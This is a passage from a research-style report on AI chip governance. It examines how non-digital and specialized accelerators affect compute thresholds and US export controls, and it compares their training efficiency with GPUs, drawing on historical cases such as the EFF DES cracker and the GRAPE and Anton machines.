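Analog in-memory chips store each weight in a memory cell as an electrical conductance, a measure of how easily current flows. IBM Research uses phase-change memory, whose cells can hold any value between two states of a material and keep it without power. The chip applies the inputs as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is its voltage times its conductance, and the currents from all the cells on a shared wire add up. A 1,000-by-1,000 grid of cells therefore multiplies a list of 1,000 numbers by a million weights in one step.

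A digital chip would need two million operations to get the same result, so the count is fairly clear, but the precision is less so. The exact sum of 1,000 products of 8-bit numbers can need 26 bits, while the converters that turn an analog chip's currents back into digital numbers typically output far fewer. An analog operation is therefore worth less than an exact 8-bit one, though the difference may not matter much for neural networks.

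Companies already sell analog chips with speed ratings like those of digital chips. Vision Systems Design's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2022) lists a chip from the start-up Mythic that is rated at 25 trillion operations per second and stores 80 million weights. Storing a model with 100 billion weights would take 1,250 of these chips. Like most analog AI chips, it is designed to run networks that are already trained. In 2023 IBM ran a speech-recognition network of 45 million weights on five analog chips. Training is harder, because the chip must change each conductance many times by tiny, accurate amounts, and memory cells respond unevenly and drift. One of the larger training experiments, by IBM in 2018, covered about 205,000 weights and simulated part of the system in software.

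Optical chips represent numbers by properties of light such as its brightness. Adjustable elements multiply by weakening or combining the beams, and a detector adds up the light that reaches it. One can count these operations in the same way as on an electrical grid. In 2024 researchers trained language models with more than a billion weights on a system in which an optical processor multiplied error signals by a fixed random matrix, at up to 1,500 trillion operations per second. Electronic chips did the rest of the training. The same year, a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing trained optical networks with millions of adjustable values mostly in the optical hardware itself, which makes these smaller networks a fairer measure of what light alone can train.

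### Computing with pulses and noise

In a neuromorphic chip, an artificial neuron adds up incoming pulses and sends one of its own when the total passes a limit. For each pulse, the chip adds one weight to the total of every neuron the pulse reaches, and neurons that don't fire require no additions. The operation count therefore depends on what one includes. Suppose a layer with a million connections processes an input in four time steps, with a tenth of the neurons firing at each step. The chip performs 400,000 additions. An ordinary network with the same connections would perform two million operations, and a digital computer that simulated every connection at every step would perform eight million. Any of these three counts could appear in a report to a regulator, and the highest is 20 times the lowest.

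So far, few such reports would be needed. In 2024 researchers used backpropagation, the standard way of working out weight changes, to train a small network on Intel's Loihi chip to recognize handwritten digits. In 2025 others adapted a language model with 370 million weights to run on the chip's successor, Loihi 2, but they had trained it elsewhere. The same year, the Chinese Academy of Sciences built SpikingBrain, a pulse-based language model with 76 billion weights, but trained it on GPUs, starting from an existing model. A regulator can count the operations in that training in the usual way.

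Arithmetic is hardest to count on thermodynamic chips. Their designers connect circuits whose voltages fluctuate randomly, and set the strength of the connections so that the pattern of fluctuations encodes the answer to a problem. The user waits for the circuits to settle and then measures them repeatedly. No step corresponds to a multiplication, so one can only estimate how many operations a digital computer would need to produce an equally good answer.

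The existing devices are very small. In 2025, the start-up Normal Computing published results from a circuit board with eight coupled cells that drew random samples and inverted an 8-by-8 matrix, a task of about 1,000 digital operations. Another start-up, Extropic, estimated the same year that its design could match GPUs on a simple image-generation benchmark with about 10,000 times less energy. That estimate is weak evidence about training a large language model, because it came from a model of a future device and a very easy task.

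### The chips reported to beat Nvidia's

News reports in October 2025 described a Chinese analog chip as 1,000 times faster than Nvidia's best. The original paper, from Peking University, is about solving matrix equations. The researchers inverted 16-by-16 matrices with 24-bit precision, which is impressive for analog circuits, and tested the method on a problem in wireless communication. The thousandfold figure is their estimate of how the approach could compare with digital processors on larger matrices at the same precision. They did not train a neural network, and standard training rarely requires inverting a matrix.

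Tsinghua's ACCEL, a 2023 chip that combines light with analog electronics, attracted similar headlines about a 3,000-fold advantage over Nvidia's A100. The paper reports a speed of 4.6 quadrillion operations per second, about 15 times the A100's peak at 16 bits. The 3,000-fold figure is for the time needed to recognize an image in a small test. ACCEL sorted pictures into as few as three categories, and an etched mask, fixed at manufacture, performed most of the operations. LightGen, an optical chip that researchers in Shanghai and Beijing presented in December 2025, can generate pictures, but its reported hundredfold gain in speed and efficiency is again for using a network, not training one.

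A regulator would be wrong to dismiss these advances, but they are not evidence of a chip that can train a general-purpose model. Adding up the chips' operations would greatly overstate how dangerous they are.

### Does US law cover a chip that is not digital?

US export controls once covered analog chips explicitly. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), which set the original chip threshold, had a separate entry for "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computing units. A technical note named units that use memristors (adjustable resistors that can store weights), light or spikes. The rule multiplied these units' trillions of operations per second by 8 and applied the same limit of 4,800, so an analog chip reached the limit at 600 trillion operations per second. To be covered, the chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes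 per second or more.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced all this with the current reference to "digital processing units". The bureau called the new paragraph simplified and said that it expanded the controls, but its explanation gave no reason for leaving out analog units. *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), a summary for clients by the law firm Arnold & Porter, repeats the phrase "digital processing units". The January 2025 text does not define the term. The entry was still in use in 2026, when the bureau amended some dates in one of its notes.

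The history favors a narrow reading. The 2022 text distinguished digital units from analog ones, and the current text mentions only one of the two. *A Growing Yard*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers some indirect support. It argues that a CPU above the limits would need a license even though the bureau left CPUs off its list of examples and may not have meant to cover them. If the wording decides that case, it should also exclude a chip it doesn't cover, even one the bureau apparently meant to include.

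The entry's examples still include "neural processors" and "in-memory processors". Some of these are analog, which is the best argument for the other side, but others are digital, so the examples would make sense even if the entry excluded analog chips.

A purely optical or analog processor is probably outside the entry, but most analog AI chips are hybrids, with digital circuits that move data and handle the steps the analog grid cannot. The Bureau of Industry and Security's wording is less favorable to sellers of these hybrids, because TPP adds up the performance of "all processing units" on the chip, without the word "digital". An official could argue that one digital processor brings the chip within the entry and that the analog grid then counts toward the total, using the bit length of its inputs. A seller could reply that the limit applies only to the digital units, which may be slow.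 Both readings are possible, so a company with such a chip would be wise to ask the bureau before exporting it.

The bureau's licensing rule for foundries narrows the gap, because it presumes that a logic chip made with a 16-nanometer or more advanced process is restricted. That presumption could apply to a hybrid chip ordered by an unknown customer before anyone considered its analog part. The foundry can overcome the presumption by confirming that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The presumption doesn't cover chips made with older processes, which analog designs often use.

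### Counting the equivalent digital operations

The 2022 rule suggests rating an unusual chip by the number of digital operations needed to do the same work, but the formula for counting them needs care. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 2N − 1 operations whenever a unit updated an output from N inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that gives 1,999, the exact number of multiplications and additions. But the rule also counted each adjustable weight as an input. A literal reading therefore makes N equal to 2,000 and the total 3,999, about twice the conventional count.

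A bigger problem is that physical processes can do a lot of arithmetic that nobody needs. The 2022 definition covered units with "zero or more" adjustable weights, so even a fixed optical mask could have received a rating. ACCEL, a chip that distinguishes a few kinds of picture, performs 4.6 quadrillion operations per second. It would have scored 36,800 under the 2022 formula, more than twice the H100's TPP. The rule's data-transfer test might have exempted the chip, but the rating would still have been far out of proportion to what the chip can do.

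The result also depends on the digital method used for comparison. A simple lens performs a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves. Doing this digitally for a million points takes about 10^12 multiplications with the textbook formula, but about 2 × 10^7 steps with the standard fast method, some 50,000 times fewer. A fair rule would use the best known digital method, but then a chip's rating would fall whenever mathematicians found a better one.

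Testing the chip on a real task avoids much of this. Before the bureau revised its rule, Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, proposed that companies submit competitive results on MLPerf, a set of standard AI speed tests, to obtain export licenses. Regulators could adapt the idea to cluster thresholds. A cluster that trains a reference model to the required accuracy as fast as 100 H100s would count as 100 H100-equivalents, whether it uses transistors or light. A fixed mask that cannot learn would score zero. However, the test requires the owner's cooperation, and the owner could deliberately run the chip slowly. A chip designed for an unusual kind of network might also do badly on the reference model but well on the network it was built for.

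For a training-run threshold the answer is simpler, at least for ordinary networks, because the formula of six operations per weight per token gives the same total if analog cells do the multiplying. A law would only need to say that this equivalent total counts. An outside inspector would have a harder time than the developer. Even for digital chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototypes for secure counting of operations and therefore rates it as a technology that still needs research. An analog grid executes no separate multiplications for a counter to record. Inspectors might instead count how often the grid's converters read out a result and multiply by the size of the grid, if the designer had given them a way to do so.

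## How far a specialized chip can outperform a GPU at training

The example of a 10^26-operation training run compared the H100 with hypothetical chips three and ten times as efficient. A real chip's potential efficiency gain over a GPU depends mainly on how much of the GPU's energy goes into work other than arithmetic.

### Where the energy goes

A chip uses energy to do arithmetic, handle instructions, move data within the chip, read and write external memory, and exchange data with other chips. These functions also compete for area, but power usually limits large chips more than area does. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) estimated that a very large chip with 5-nanometer transistors would lose about 70% of its potential speed if it had to stay under 800 watts. Adding multipliers to a GPU would therefore increase its speed by less than the extra area suggests.

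Before a processor can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. On a CPU, these steps use far more energy than the arithmetic. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gives the example of an instruction that uses 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to add two 16-bit numbers, although the addition needs only 0.03. A processor that applies each instruction to several numbers at once spreads that energy over more arithmetic, but slides from Stanford's CS149 course (2025) show that when such a processor encodes video, its arithmetic circuits still use only a small share of the energy.

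Reading data also takes more energy the farther away it is stored. According to Dally's slides, reading a 32-bit word takes 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits, 50 from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip, and 640 from a separate memory chip. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes 1.5 picojoules. Most of these figures come from an old 45-nanometer process. Modern chips use less energy for everything, but reading from external memory still takes much more energy than arithmetic.

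Suppose a chip multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of 16-bit numbers. That takes a billion multiply-add steps, which use 1.5 millijoules. If the chip fetched both inputs from external memory at every step, the fetches would use another 640 millijoules. If it instead fetched each number once, kept it on the chip and used it 1,000 times, those fetches would use only 0.64 millijoules.

Training processes thousands of tokens together, so a chip can use each weight it loads from memory for many calculations. When a chatbot writes a single reply, the chip must load every weight again for each new token, and it spends most of its time waiting for that data. A chip that stores the weights close to its processors can therefore outperform a GPU by much more at inference than at training.

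### An upper bound from Amdahl's law

If a designer can remove some share of a chip's energy use entirely, the most the chip can gain in efficiency is

gain = 1 ÷ (1 − removable share).

The share of a GPU's energy use that specialization can remove limits how much more efficient a specialized chip can be. This is a form of Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for running time. If 20% of the energy is removable, the specialized chip can be at most 1.25 times as efficient. A threefold gain requires removing two thirds of the energy, and a tenfold gain requires removing 90%.

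According to Dally's slides, handling a GPU instruction on a 45-nanometer process takes about 30 picojoules, whether the instruction starts one multiplication or dozens.

| What one instruction does | Energy for arithmetic | Energy for handling | Largest gain from removing the handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 21× |
| Four multiply-adds | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 6× |
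| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 1.27× |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 30 pJ | 1.19× |

Before GPUs had matrix instructions, a specialized chip could have gained a lot by removing this overhead. In a June 2026 lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally put the overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so removing it could now yield a gain of about 1.1 times.

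Dally works for the leading GPU maker, and the 11% covers only the handling of instructions. A GPU also uses energy to move numbers between its caches, registers and matrix circuits, and a more specialized design could shorten some of those trips. If, for illustration, such movement takes another 30% of the energy, a chip that eliminated instruction handling and halved the movement would use 26% less energy and be 1.35 times as efficient. A chip that eliminated both would still be only 1.7 times as efficient. External memory and links between chips offer less room for savings, because a given training method has to store and exchange about the same data on any hardware.

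### How GPUs caught up with the first TPU

Some much larger gains are real but out of date. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first TPU, which had a grid of 65,536 multipliers. Numbers pass directly from one multiplier to the next in this grid, called a systolic array, so the chip seldom has to return them to memory. The TPU did about 30 times as much work per watt as GPUs of the time and 80 times as much as CPUs.

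Those figures are for inference with 8-bit integers. The GPUs in the comparison ran neural networks with 32-bit numbers and had no matrix circuits. In Dally's energy table, multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 picojoules and multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7, so shorter numbers alone could explain much of the thirtyfold gain.

Nvidia then adopted the same ideas, adding matrix instructions for 16-bit numbers in 2017, 8-bit floating-point numbers in 2022 and 4-bit ones in 2024. Dally calculates in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) that the peak inference speed of a single Nvidia GPU rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years. Shorter numbers account for a factor of 32, instructions that do more work for 12.5, better manufacturing processes for 3, skipping zeros for 2, and doubling the silicon area for another 2. Training improved less, because developers usually train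 with longer numbers and rarely skip zeros. But by adding matrix instructions, Nvidia removed the roughly 12.5-fold advantage that a chip with matrix circuits would have had over a GPU without them.

Google's chips became more general. The first TPU could not train neural networks. For TPU v2, released in 2017, Google added floating-point arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory, circuits for calculations other than matrix multiplication, and links that joined 256 chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that all these features are now common in rival training chips.

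Google's and Nvidia's chips now have similar specifications. Google's Ironwood TPU, from 2025, peaks at 4,614 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and its 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory deliver 7.3 terabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, announced a year earlier, peaks at about 5,000 trillion such operations per second without skipping zeros, and has the same amount of memory, which delivers 8 terabytes per second.

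### Better designs or better transistors?

A new accelerator is often much faster than an old one because it has more and better transistors. GPU makers can buy those transistors too, so the gain that matters for compute thresholds is the part that comes from design. Fuchs and Wentzlaff tried to isolate that part by using data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how fast a chip should be given its transistors, area and power. They divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement the model predicted. If a chip is 20 times as fast as its predecessor and its transistors account for a factor of 10, the design accounts for the remaining factor of 2.

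Design gains were small in established fields. Video-decoding chips became up to 64 times as fast, but the best of them used their transistors no better than the oldest chip in the sample. GPUs rendered games 13 to 16 times as fast after four changes of manufacturing process, but design contributed a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. Design gains for Bitcoin-mining chips were also small after a large initial jump. Gains were larger for image-recognition networks on reconfigurable chips, where design improved performance by a factor of up to 6 in about two years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being new and expected the gains to level off.

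"The Accelerator Wall: Limits of Chip Specialization" concludes that moving to a new kind of chip brings a large gain only once. After that, designers run out of better ways to arrange a fixed number of transistors, a limit the paper calls the accelerator wall. Training is a highly parallel task. According to a post on Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, such tasks are especially dependent on transistors because designers speed them up by adding more processing units.

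The history of AI chips since 2019 partly conflicts with this. By Dally's count, better manufacturing accounts for only a factor of 3 in the 5,000-fold gain. That factor covers only energy efficiency, however, whereas Fuchs and Wentzlaff also credit manufacturing with the increase in transistors. Much of the rest of the gain came from representing numbers with 4 bits instead of 32. Nobody can repeat that eightfold cut, so the wall may be real but further away than it looked in 2019.

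Jouppi and colleagues say that TPUs have overcome the accelerator wall, citing a 3,600-fold increase in the peak speed of Google's largest training systems between 2017 and 2025. But the newer system has 36 times as many chips, and a factor of two in the hundredfold gain per chip came from counting 8-bit instead of 16-bit operations. Peak speed per watt rose 29-fold, also partly because of the switch to 8-bit numbers. The paper doesn't separate the effects of better transistors and better design, so its figures are good evidence that TPUs keep improving but don't refute Fuchs and Wentzlaff.

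### Current chips compared at training

The most informative comparison is between chips of the same generation. *TPU v4* (2023) compares Google's TPU v4 chip with Nvidia's A100, which also used a 7-nanometer process. In systems of similar size, the TPU was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast on standard training tests, and the A100 drew 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives 1.6 to 3.2 times as much training per unit of energy for the TPU. The true range is probably narrower, because the TPU's largest advantages in speed and power may not come from the same test. The speed and power figures are Google's own, but they were measured during actual training.

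Software complicates even a fair comparison. Nvidia reported in 2023 that better software had made its existing A100s up to 2.5 times as fast on the MLPerf training tests within two and a half years. That speedup is as large as the TPU's advantage in energy. A group with a secret chip would have to write all such software itself.

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a reference model to a set quality. In the November 2026 round, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its new Vera Rubin GPUs were 1.4 to 2 times as fast per chip as the previous generation. With 1,024 chips, they completed the test based on the language model DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes for the older GPUs. A specialized chip therefore has to be up to twice as fast as one generation of GPUs to match the next.

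In the same round, Google (2026) published ten results for Ironwood and for Nvidia GPUs in its data centers. Schilling (2026) wrote in the headline of *MLPerf Training v6.1* that Google had kept pace. Nvidia still had the fastest time on every test, but the fastest time reflects the number of chips as much as their quality, and Nvidia's entry used 10,240 GPUs in one case. About 80% of the entries in the main division ran on Nvidia hardware, so the round provides only limited evidence about the alternatives.

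Makers of specialized chips also choose which tests to enter. The Decoder noted that Google's Ironwood and the wafer-sized chips from Cerebras were missing from a 2026 round of inference tests. A company with a tenfold advantage would have a strong commercial reason to prove it in public, but a chip's absence is weak evidence that it lacks such an advantage, because entering takes engineers' time.

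Price comparisons can make a chip's design look better than it is. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested Ironwood at inference in 2026 and found that at one setting it produced about 5% more tokens per second than a B200 and 50% more per dollar, so most of its advantage per dollar came from a lower hourly cost. Bu Shuqing, reporting on the tests for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, added that Nvidia kept its lead in 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood does not support directly. Amazon likewise advertised its Trainium2 chip in 2024 as giving 30% to 40% better value than rented GPUs. That is Amazon's own figure for cost, and it is weak evidence about energy use.

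Specialized chips can train leading models. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that most of the training and inference infrastructure for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 consisted of TPUs and Trainium chips.

Cerebras makes a wafer-sized chip with 44 gigabytes of memory placed among the arithmetic circuits, so numbers travel shorter distances. The company rates its third-generation system at 125 quadrillion FLOP/s for about 23 kilowatts. That is about 2.2 times the FLOP/s per watt of an Nvidia server with eight B200s, but the comparison uses peak ratings rather than a measured training run.

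Huawei's Ascend chips are also specialized for neural networks, but they are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's GPUs. Huawei's CloudMatrix system of 384 Ascend 910C chips is rated at about 300 quadrillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and draws an estimated 560 kilowatts. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs is rated at about 180 quadrillion FLOP/s and draws about 145 kilowatts, so the Huawei system uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Export controls have restricted Huawei to older manufacturing processes, and specialization has not made up for that disadvantage.

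However, the Ascend chips work well enough for very large runs. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had used 8,192 of them to train a model with 135 billion weights on 13.2 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, this training took about 1.07 × 10^25 operations, just above the European threshold.

### Why training needs a flexible chip

In training, the backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order and uses intermediate results from the forward pass, so the chip must store or recompute those results. A chip wired to carry data through the layers in only one direction can run a trained model but can't train one.

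Training also takes much more memory than inference. A common setup uses 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its latest adjustment, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages of past adjustments, which the optimizer uses to decide how far to change each weight. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, or at least nine B200s with 192 gigabytes each, before counting any intermediate results. For inference with 4-bit weights, the same model needs about 50 gigabytes and fits on one B200.

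The numbers used in training are harder to represent, because adjustments to the weights can be extremely small. Google's engineers found that neural networks need a wide range more than fine precision, so for TPU v2 they designed a 16-bit format that uses more of its bits for range. Most of the shorter floating-point formats that followed do the same.

A large training run also needs fast links between chips. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips trains its own copy of the network on different data. After each batch, all the groups must combine their adjustments to the weights before they continue. If the network has 100 billion weights and each adjustment takes 2 bytes, every group has 200 gigabytes to share per batch, so slow links would leave the chips idle while they wait.

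One faulty chip can stop a whole training run. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several systems of 8,960 TPUs each, and training progressed at about 93% of the rate it could have reached without failures. Google does this with spare chips and optical switches that route data around faulty machines. Google's Ironwood chip also has circuits that check for silent calculation errors, which can damage a model without stopping the run. A newcomer who leaves out such features saves some silicon but may lose more time to failures.

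Faster matrix circuits speed up only part of a training run. If matrix multiplication takes 80% of the running time on a GPU and a new chip does it ten times as fast, the whole run becomes about 3.6 times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before. That 20% includes scaling, comparing and sorting numbers, as well as waiting for other chips, though the details depend on the neural network.

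Networks also change while an accelerator is being designed and deployed, which Jouppi and colleagues say takes two to three years. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, after TPU v2 was designed. Transformers made up 21% of Google's TPU workload within 15 months, and 74% by 2026. TPU v2 could run them because its designers had made it flexible enough. Google also sped up data exchange and sorting in transformers by reusing circuits it had built for recommendation systems.

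The training process is changing as well. Because reinforcement learning includes so much inference, it needs chips good at both inference and training. Nvidia's new GPUs were twice as fast as their predecessors on the DeepSeek-V3 test but only 1.4 times as fast on the reinforcement learning test. MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, keeps changing the tests for the same reason, and it linked two new benchmarks in its June round to rapid changes in AI (MLCommons, 2026). A chip built around the older tests might have been less useful by the time it reached a data center.

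### The case for larger gains

Etched, the start-up that designed the transformer chip Sohu, has argued that only 3.3% of the transistors in an H100 perform matrix multiplication. A chip that used a larger share for multiplication might be much faster, but the other transistors are not necessarily wasted. Many of them hold data close to the multipliers, and a chip full of active multipliers would soon reach its limits on power and memory. Etched also designed Sohu for inference, which avoids most of the difficulties of training.

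An experimental Nvidia chip appears to be more than ten times as efficient as the H100, but rough corrections for number format and voltage reduce that to about 1.2 to 2.5 times. Dally's 2023 slides rate the test chip at 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, against 9 trillion for the H100. The test chip's figure is for 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, while the H100's is for 8-bit numbers. Moving from 4-bit to 8-bit numbers would raise the energy per operation by a factor of 2 to 4. The researchers also ran the test chip at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range. Energy per operation rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so at 0.67 volts, another setting they tested, the chip would use about 2.1 times as much. The test chip also does only inference and has none of the H100's external memory or links.

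Lowering the voltage still saves energy, but it slows the chip. The test chip's clock ran more than 11 times slower at the bottom of its voltage range than at the top. An owner who cared more about saving electricity than money could buy many more chips and run them slowly, but could also do this with GPUs, within narrower limits.

New kinds of memory may increase efficiency further, since stacking memory directly on top of the arithmetic circuits would shorten the data transfers that use the most energy. In his 2024 slides, Dally predicts a further tenfold gain in efficiency from better data movement, sparsity and number formats together. But he was describing future Nvidia products, and he calls the company's experimental accelerators testbeds for GPU cores. If GPU makers adopt the same improvements, a specialized chip has an advantage only while its designers are ahead.

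Gains from separate sources can also multiply. Suppose a chip is 1.5 times as efficient as a GPU at ordinary arithmetic and can also skip every zero. If a full-scale training run on this chip matched the 2.5-fold cut in operations from Cerebras's sparse training experiment, the two gains together would cut the run's energy use by a factor of 3.75. Each step is plausible, but no one has demonstrated the combination on a large model.

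AI may change what small teams can design. Google says in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* that its AlphaChip system has produced better layouts for recent TPUs. Layout is only one stage of design, and a better layout doesn't remove the need for arithmetic or memory. AI may have a greater effect by reducing design labor, which Dally estimates at about 3,000 person-years for a new GPU. If AI agents did much of that work and also wrote the software for an unfamiliar chip, developers could build chips for a particular network before it became outdated. This would considerably weaken the argument that models change too quickly for such specialized chips to be useful, though the energy limits would remain.

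The evidence supports an energy advantage of about 1.2 to 3 times for a specialized chip in large-scale training, if it is made with the same generation of transistors as the best GPUs. The low end is what a designer could gain by removing instruction handling and a little of the data movement. The high end is close to the most favorable reading of Google's results against the A100. A gain of 4 or 5 times is possible if sparse training works at scale or if a specialized chip gets new memory before GPUs do. No published training result supports a tenfold gain over a current GPU.

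Which GPU a specialized chip is compared with matters as much as the size of its advantage. A chip designed to be three times as efficient as today's best GPU would take two or three years to finish, and by then it would be competing with better GPUs.

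## Earlier special-purpose machines: codebreaking, simulation and Bitcoin

An advantage of up to three times is small compared with that of some earlier custom hardware. Machines for codebreaking, scientific simulation and Bitcoin mining have outperformed general-purpose computers by factors of fifty to several hundred, sometimes on the budget of a small charity. Those tasks have features that large-model training mostly lacks.

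### The machine that broke DES

From 1977, US agencies protected unclassified data with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and many companies adopted it too. DES scrambles a message using a secret 56-bit key, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Anyone who can try them all can read the message.

The US government restricted exports of encryption by key length, partly because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes a 1992 deal that gave quick approval to products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to find as a 40-bit key. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) then allowed exports of 56-bit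 products for two years if the seller promised to develop versions that let officials decrypt messages without the user's help. The bureau is now the Bureau of Industry and Security, which sets the chip thresholds.

Like a compute threshold, the export limit used one number to represent how hard a task was, and officials judged that difficulty by general-purpose computers. In March 1998, a Justice Department official told the Senate that decrypting a single 56-bit message had taken 14,000 Pentium-class computers four months. But in 1993, Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research had published a detailed design for a custom machine that would have cost about $1 million and found a key in three and a half hours on average.

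The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a cheaper machine to prove the point. Fewer than ten people, all part-time, finished the project in about 18 months, including the early research. EFF's *Cracking DES* (1998) gives a budget of $210,000, including $80,000 for labor. The final cost was under $250,000. Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed* attributes most of the expense to one-time research and design, although EFF's budget assigned 62% to materials.

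The machine consisted of an ordinary PC and thousands of copies of one simple circuit, which EFF called a search unit. Each unit decrypted eight bytes of the message with a trial key and checked whether each byte could be a letter, digit or punctuation mark. About a quarter of all byte values pass this check, so only about one wrong key in 65,000 passed all eight. The unit then tested those keys on a second block of eight bytes, which left about 16 million candidates over the whole range of keys for the PC to examine. Each unit tried 2.5 million keys per second, each chip held 24 units, and the machine had more than 1,800 chips.

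In July 1998 the machine won a public codebreaking contest in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, set by volunteers who linked their computers over the internet. These times overstate the machine's advantage, because it happened to find the key after searching about a quarter of the possibilities, whereas the volunteers had to search 85%, according to Diffie (1998). On average the machine would have needed four and a half days. Comparing speeds is fairer. The volunteers peaked at 34 billion keys per second, and O'Reilly, the book's publisher, said the largest volunteer effort used more than 50,000 processors. If all of them were running at the peak, one custom chip did the work of about 90 of those processors.

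In EFF's announcement of the result, Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, pointed out that nobody can use a vast internet collaboration against real secret messages, because nobody can hide one. A few cabinets of custom chips are easy to hide. A very efficient training chip would likewise let developers train models in small, easily hidden facilities instead of the large data centers that inspectors now look for.

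### Did a chip undo the export rule?

Two months after the contest, the Clinton administration announced that exporters of 56-bit products would no longer have to plan for key recovery. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) put the change into effect that December. By January 2000, companies could export products with keys of any length to non-government customers after a technical review, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000).

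The machine seems to have played a smaller role in ending the rule than the timing suggests. Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to internet commerce, which needed strong encryption, and to open-source software, which officials could not control. They also mention a court challenge, pressure from Congress and the military's wish to buy commercial products. They do not mention EFF's machine, even though Diffie had written the foreword to the book about it. Customers abroad already wanted 128-bit keys, so a rule that allowed only 56-bit keys would probably have failed even without the machine.

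The machine showed that products within the export limit gave poor protection, but it did not help anyone evade the limit. A 40-bit key, the longest that exporters could sell freely for most of the 1990s, would have lasted about six seconds on average. Such a key had as many possible values as ever, but searching them now took far less time and money. A much better chip could likewise reduce the time and money needed to reach a training-run threshold. EFF's machine still had to try some 18 quadrillion keys to win the contest, and a rule that counted trial decryptions would have counted all of them.

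Users of encryption could offset faster codebreaking machines by using longer keys, with almost no burden to themselves. Adding ten bits to a key cancels out a thousandfold improvement in hardware, and EFF's machine would have needed far longer than the age of the universe to break a 128-bit key. AI regulators lack such an easy remedy, because lowering a training-run threshold to compensate for a better chip would bring many more harmless models under the rule.

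### Simulating gravity and molecules

Astronomers at the University of Tokyo began building their GRAPE machines (short for "gravity pipe") in 1989. To simulate a star cluster, a computer must calculate the pull of every star on every other, which for a million stars means about a trillion pairs at each step. GRAPE's chips calculated only these forces, while an ordinary computer updated the stars' positions. The chips' circuits implemented the formula for gravity as a pipeline that took in positions and produced one force every clock cycle.

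GRAPE-6, completed in 2002, had 2,048 chips, each with six pipelines running at 90 million cycles per second. Its designers counted 57 ordinary operations for each pair of stars, which gives the machine a peak of about 63 trillion operations per second. GRAPE-6 cost 500 million yen. Japan's Earth Simulator, then the fastest general supercomputer, cost roughly 100 times as much and peaked at 41 trillion operations per second. This comparison can overstate GRAPE-6's advantage, because for some problems a general computer can use approximate methods that skip most of the pairs.

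GRAPE's lead over general hardware did not last. In 2009 astronomers in the Netherlands released software that let ordinary graphics cards replace a GRAPE-6. GRAPE's Japanese designers had already made their next machine, GRAPE-DR, programmable, partly because custom chips had become too expensive to develop for a single scientific problem.

D. E. Shaw Research, a private company, built Anton to simulate how proteins and other molecules move. Each step of such a simulation covers about 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes 400 billion steps, one after another. The first Anton began running in 2008 with 512 custom chips. On a standard test with 23,558 atoms, it simulated about 17 microseconds per day, about fifty or more times as much as general parallel computers, which managed a few hundred nanoseconds at most. In 2010 the company published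 a protein simulation that covered a full millisecond, about 100 times longer than any before it.

Anton was a larger project than GRAPE. Its 2007 design paper has more than two dozen authors, though the company has not published the cost. Anton has also kept its lead for longer. In 2014, by the company's measurements, the second Anton ran the same test 180 times as fast as any general-purpose machine.

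Like chips used to train AI, Anton's chips had to exchange results at every step. To simulate 17 microseconds per day, they had about 13 millionths of a second per step to calculate the forces, share them and move the atoms. Adding ordinary processors eventually stops helping because messages between them take too long, so Anton's designers built a network with very short delays. But each chip handled only about 46 atoms, and the data for them fit easily on the chip. In training, the amount of data is a bigger difficulty than the delay of each message.

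### Bitcoin mining from CPU to ASIC

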